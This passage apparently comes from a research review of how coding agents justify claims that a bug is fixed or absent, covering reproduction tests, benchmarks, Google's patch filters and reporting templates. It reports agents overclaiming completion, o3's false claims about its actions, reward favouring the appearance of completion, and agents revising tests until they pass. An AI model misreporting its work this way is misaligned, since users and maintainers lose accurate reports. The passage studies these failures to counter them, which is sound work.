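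Experiments on mathematics suggest how this happens. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained small models from scratch on controlled mixtures of text and found that reinforcement learning amplified one style in the mixture and suppressed the others. In Wang and colleagues' study of opening words, reinforcement learning raised the probability that Olmo 3 would begin with its "Okay" cue from 0.14 to 0.65. *Select and Improve* (2026) explains such changes as selection, in which the model learns to use whichever of its existing strategies works best on each problem, so its mix of strategies comes to match the mix of tasks.

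Reinforcement learning on live bugs should amplify the habit of editing code, imitated from contributors, and suppress the habit of replying "works for me", imitated from triagers. Any false claims that a bug is absent would then persist in spite of the reward. Researchers should count claims made after a relevant test separately from those made without one, because some may be honest mistakes.

Reward is more likely to amplify unverified fix claims, because a judge or a user may reward them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents asked to review a set of documents claimed to have finished about as often after reading less than a tenth of it as after reading nearly all of it. The paper suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion, and notes that OpenAI blamed graders for the false claims its o3 model made about its own actions.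 Testing that explanation was beyond the study's scope.

To detect whether reward amplifies imitation, researchers would have to vary both the training text and the reward in the same experiment. Suppose that without examples of unverified claims in the training text, 4% of reports contain one both before and after reinforcement learning with a judge. With the examples, the rate is 8% before and 40% after. Removing either the examples or the reinforcement learning would prevent most of the unverified claims, so the claims can't be divided into separate shares for each cause. An experiment that varied only the text and stopped before reinforcement learning would find a four-point difference and miss the 32-point increase that follows.

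The table gives the predictions for each cause acting alone. If reward amplifies an imitated habit, editing the text should have an effect that grows during reinforcement learning.

| Design | Prediction if agents imitate closures | Prediction if reward is responsible | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare checkpoints | False absence claims appear before reinforcement learning | Needless edits increase during reinforcement learning; so do unverified fix claims if a judge reads the report | Not for bug reports; Yao and colleagues did it for sycophancy |
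| Remove or relabel closure threads and retrain | False absence claims become rarer and stay rarer after reinforcement learning | Little difference after the same reinforcement learning | Not for closure threads; Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI |
| Fine-tune on closure threads | False absence claims increase, repeat maintainers' reasons and survive reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on live bugs removes the increase | Not for closure threads; Khalifa and colleagues used examples of cheating |
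| Trace claims to training documents | Closure threads rank highly, and removing them reduces false absence claims | Removing highly ranked closure threads changes little | Not for claims about bugs; Xiao and Aranguri traced compliance with harmful requests |

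## Requiring evidence before a bug is called fixed or absent

The most useful evidence that an agent has fixed a bug is a test that fails for the reported reason before the change and passes after it. In a recent benchmark, the best agent wrote such tests for about two thirds of the reported bugs. Agents also rely on much weaker checks. In a study of GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly half of the checks that passed after an edit would also have passed on the faulty code. A claim that a bug is absent is harder to support, because a test that never fails may have missed the bug.

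### From a failing test to a fix

For the calendar bug, the agent could start with this test:

```python
def test_export_keeps_event_in_repeated_hour():
    event = Event("Night train", datetime(2026, 10, 25, 2, 30), zone="Europe/Berlin")
    assert "Night train" in export_csv([event])
```

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the test on the unchanged code. It should fail on the last line because the exported text has no row for the event, which is what the user in Berlin reported.
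2. Change the export function.
3. Run the same test again, unedited, and see it pass.
4. Run the project's existing tests to find out whether the change broke anything else.

The test sets the time zone itself. Without that line, the test would pass in step 1 on a machine set to UTC. The agent could have learned that the time zone matters by reading the export code or asking the user.

A failure in step 1 proves little until the agent has read the error message. If the agent misspells the time zone as "Europe/Berln", Python stops with an unknown time zone error before the program exports anything. The test would fail in the same way even after the bug was fixed.

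A test can even fail before an edit and pass after it when the bug hasn't been fixed. Suppose the agent plans to add a function called `resolve_repeated_hour` and writes a test that imports it. Before the edit, the test crashes because the function doesn't exist. After the edit, the import works and the test passes, even if the export still drops the row. The change from fail to pass proves only that the agent added the function.

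Real agents make similar mistakes. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, sorted 435 unsuccessful tests by cause. One test for Django crashed because it never created the database table it needed. Another, for the astronomy library Astropy, followed the bug report correctly until its final check, which looked only for an empty list. Errors in the mechanics and implementation of the tests were more common than misunderstandings of the bug reports.

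One of the tools in that study, AssertFlip, guards against crashes by first writing a test that passes on the faulty code, then reversing the final check. For the calendar, the first version would assert that the row is missing. A test with a misspelled time zone could never pass, so the mistake would show up before the tool reversed the check.

### How often agents write a valid test

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts SWE-bench so that agents write tests instead of repairs. An agent succeeds if at least one of its tests fails on the faulty code and all of them pass with the maintainers' fix. With GPT-4, SWE-agent succeeded on 15.9% of 276 issues, and on 18.5% when the prompt told it to run its tests before submitting them.

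*Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) applied the same standard to 340 issues in eight programming languages. The table compares its results for the more capable OpenAI and Anthropic models with the 2024 result for SWE-agent when given the extra instruction.

| Agent | Issues with a test that failed on the faulty code | Issues with a test that also passed on the fix | Success |
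|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 (2024) | 46.4% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% |

An agent can check that its test fails on the faulty code, but it has no correct fix to check that the test then passes. In 2024, fewer than half of the issues with a failing test had one that also passed on the correct fix. For Claude Opus 5 the proportion is about nine in ten, so a failing test is now much stronger evidence that the agent has reproduced the bug. The two sets of issues differ, but the newer one is probably harder, because the 2024 issues all came from Python projects and every agent in 2026 did better on Python than on average. Claude Opus 5, for example, succeeded on 33 of 40 Python issues and 21 of 40 C++ issues.

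In about 14% of the issues, Claude Opus 5 wrote both a valid test and at least one test that the correct fix would fail. An agent trying to pass all of its own tests would then have to depart from the correct fix.

Success depends on the harness as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 31% of the issues with a harness derived from SWE-agent and 58% with one derived from OpenHands. Across languages, agents had trouble working out setup that the report didn't mention. They also sometimes revised a test so that it no longer captured the reported behaviour, so an agent that keeps editing until its test runs may end up testing something else.

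### What passing checks prove

Agents choose most of their checks without anyone asking for a reproduction test. To measure what these checks are worth, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded 643 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 Python tasks. They replayed each check that followed the agent's first edit on the faulty code, on the agent's own version and on the maintainers' fix. For 2,548 passing checks, they could compare all three results:

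| On the faulty code | On the maintainers' fix | What the agent learned from the pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The tested part of the bug is gone | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | The behaviour changed, in a way the correct fix does not match | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | The edit did not break this behaviour | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Nothing reliable, since the correct fix would fail | 1.2% |

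Xu and Wu give the example of a program that formats dates wrongly for some countries. The agent edits the program and checks that the output is text. The check passes, but it would also have passed before the edit.

Step 4 of the procedure consists of checks that pass on both the faulty and the patched code. These checks are useful, but they aren't enough on their own. In 23.8% of the runs without any feedback, the agent submitted a patch even though none of its informative-looking passing checks would have failed on the faulty code. Xu and Wu ignored checks made before the first edit, so a reproduction that the agent never repeated doesn't count. This rule is right for judging a claimed fix, because the agent has to see the failure disappear.

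A harness can replay a check on the original, faulty code while the agent is still working. Xu and Wu tried this, telling the agent after each new passing check whether the check also passed on the original code. In other runs, they sent only a general reminder to consider whether the check was relevant.

| | No message | Reminder | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with only uninformative passes | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
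| Tasks solved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The agent collected better evidence but did not fix more bugs. The better evidence is still valuable to a user who reads only the work report, because it gives the agent grounds for saying the bug is fixed. But the gain over the reminder was below ten percentage points, which Xu and Wu had set in advance as the smallest gain that would matter in practice. The gain also did not appear with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 of the tasks.

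A stricter harness may work better. When the harness required a plan first and a verification phase before submission, 8.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on the same 20 tasks ended with uninformative passes, compared with 18.9% in the usual loop. The sample is too small to tell how much of that difference would remain in a larger one.

### Whether reproduction tests improve repairs

The evidence is mixed on whether a valid failing test helps an agent repair a bug. Mini-SWE-agent already tries to reproduce a bug before editing. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced that step with each of three specialised test generators and gave each version 100 bugs. The agent repaired 74 with its own tests and 71, 71 and 73 with the generators' tests. These differences are too small to show harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

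A valid test may cover only part of the bug report. In a Django bug, Chinese characters appeared as escape codes on both an editing page and a read-only page. The generated test checked only the editing page. The agent fixed that page, saw the test pass and submitted its patch without fixing the read-only page.

SWE-Doctor, which Guo and colleagues then built, writes a separate test for each behaviour the report asks for. It discards tests that crash before they reach the relevant code and runs the others in a debugger. The agent that writes the patch receives the debugger's findings instead of an instruction to make the tests pass. Across five models, SWE-Doctor repaired an average of 75.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On 107 harder bugs from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-Doctor repaired 59.4% and mini-SWE-agent 50.5%.

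SWE-Doctor's advantage on the harder bugs was just as large where the generated tests failed even on the correct fix, so watching the faulty program run can apparently help even when the test is invalid. SWE-Doctor also spent more per bug (on the easier set, $0.43 instead of $0.23), and some of its gain may come from the extra computing.

*ReProAgent* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. Using its reproduction tests as feedback raised successful repairs from 99 to 120 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and from 194 to 226 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. That system started from a much lower success rate than mini-SWE-agent, so it had more room to improve. With strong agents, the better argument for requiring a reproduction test is that it supports the claim in the work report, whether or not it improves the patch.

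### Google's two filters

Developers can also use evidence to decide which patches a person should see. Mündler and colleagues kept only the patches that passed tests generated by SWE-agent, which more than doubled the share of correct patches to 47.8% but discarded four fifths of the correct ones. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Google used to try to manage the same trade-off.

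Before the agent starts, the first filter uses a model to read the bug's title and description and estimate the probability that the agent will succeed. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt the bug. Google calls this abstention, but the word means something different in FixedBench, where the right answer was sometimes that no bug remained. Every bug in Google's study needed a code change, so a person still has to fix any bug the filter rejects.

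The second filter examines finished patches and removes any that break the build or existing tests, or that come from runs whose last test command failed. A model then reads the report and the original source files and describes what a correct fix should do. In a second call, the model compares the patch and its test results with that description.

Cambronero and colleagues tried the filters on 174 bugs that people had reported inside Google, with 20 repair attempts for each. They used a hidden fail-to-pass test to judge whether each patch was correct.

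| Filters | Bugs remaining | Success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention, then the model's yes-or-no verdict | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention, then only the top quarter of patches by confidence | 25 | 35% |
| Abstention, then only the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

The strictest setting makes a reviewer's time far more productive but loses many repairs. Judging from the published percentages, abstention kept only 17 of the 47 bugs that the agent had repaired at least once. The second filter would have let through 54% of correct patches with its yes-or-no verdict, 36% with the top-quarter rule and 16% with the top-tenth rule. These losses are tolerable while the rejected bugs stay open, but not if the project treats a rejection as a reason to close the report.

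The second filter also approved an incorrect patch. In one report, a number was supposed to appear without decimals only in a particular case, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The model approved the patch because its description of a correct fix had also missed that condition.

Another part of the study covered 50 bugs at Google found by sanitizers, tools that detect errors such as misuse of memory. Each bug came with a test that triggered it, but on average people accepted only about half of the patches that passed this test. The second filter raised the rate to 65% at best. On 198 crashes caused by missing values, which came with a record of the crash but not necessarily a test, the filter raised acceptance from 38% to 62%.

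### What a "could not reproduce" report should contain

An agent often fails to trigger a bug because of problems with its own setup or trouble operating the software, and these failures are not evidence that the bug is gone. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) automatically reproduces real bugs in agent software and lists why its attempts failed. The environment alone caused 133 of 180 failures with GPT-4.1-mini and 171 of 179 with Kimi K2.5, through problems such as packages that would not install, full disks and missing logs. For bugs on websites, *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026) attributes 60% to 74% of failures to trouble operating the page.

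An agent should therefore first establish whether its attempt reached the operation in the report. Gao records a check that crashes before its test begins as "unknown", not as a failed test, and the same rule suits reproduction. If the attempt did reach the operation and nothing went wrong, the agent should give enough detail for someone else to judge the attempt. For the Berlin report, that could look like this:

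| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The version in the report and the newest build |
| Environment | Windows laptop, clock set to UTC, new user profile |
| Steps and result | Created an event at 02:30 on 25 October 2026 and exported the month; the row was present |
| Number of runs | Three on each version, with no failures |
| Differences from the reporter's setup | Her time zone and calendar settings are unknown; UTC has no clock changes |
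| What would change the verdict | A missing row after a run in her time zone, or a copy of her calendar that shows the fault |
| Status | Unresolved; waiting for her time zone |

If an agent can't show that a bug is fixed or absent, it should leave the report open with the status "unresolved", and its task should not count as solved. Many instructions don't allow for that. The FixedBench prompt that permitted agents to make no change told them either to repair the bug or to say that it wasn't present. An agent that can't support either claim needs a third option. Similarly, the Next.js research agent may not recommend closing an issue on a failed reproduction alone.

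An agent that has only read the code also needs to say so. Streed, in *AI-Assisted Triage Needs Receipts*, describes a bug he came across while sorting more than 900 open issues at Prefect, which makes workflow automation software. A Prefect process crashed when a container, an isolated package of software, had finished and removed itself. The code already handled the "not found" error that Docker, the usual container program, returns in this case, so an agent reading it could easily conclude that the bug was fixed. But the reporter used Podman, which imitates Docker and returned a general server error instead. Running the code with Docker would have misled the agent too, so it had to run the code with Podman or find the problem in Podman's issue tracker.

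Streed allows three outcomes for an issue: close it with proof, confirm the bug and describe a fix, or set a date after which it closes if nobody has reproduced it. The third is still a stale closure, though with better notice, and should be labelled "not reproduced". He also prefers a confident wrong verdict to a vague one, because somebody will correct the wrong one. Such a correction is doubtful for old reports, since the people who filed them may no longer be reading. His account is based on one maintainer's experience and includes no count of errors.

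### Costs and limits

An agent cannot reproduce some bugs, for example because it lacks the graphics card or phone on which the program fails, or the customer data that triggers the fault. It can still write a test and ask the reporter to run it, but until a result comes back it has only a proposed fix. An agent can sometimes trigger a rare timing fault by adding a delay at the suspected point, but it should then say that the result applies to the altered program. Repairs to timing faults are also hard to review. Google's second filter made results slightly worse for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that the filter approved patches that fixed the race with locks developers would not accept.

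Even well-documented bugs don't always come with a suitable test. According to *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), SWT-Bench left out 67 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified because their tests didn't suit this kind of evaluation. A person may need to check changes to wording or a page's appearance.

Requiring evidence takes a moderate amount of extra computing. In Xu and Wu's experiment, replaying checks on the faulty code took a median of 11 seconds per run, and runs with this feedback used about 12% more text than runs without messages. Writing several tests and debugging each one, as SWE-Doctor does, can nearly double the cost of an easy repair. For a spelling mistake in a menu, an agent could reasonably skip the test and report that it made the change but did not run the program.

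It is harder to stop an agent from meeting the requirement without reproducing the bug, for example with a test that fails only because it imports a function the agent hasn't written yet. A detector that only reads the agent's records might miss this. The harness can prevent some of these cases by saving the test before the first edit, running that saved copy afterwards, and rejecting failures that occur before the program reaches the reported operation. It can't determine whether the test expects the right behaviour, so the reporter or a maintainer has to read the test, preferably before the agent starts the repair.
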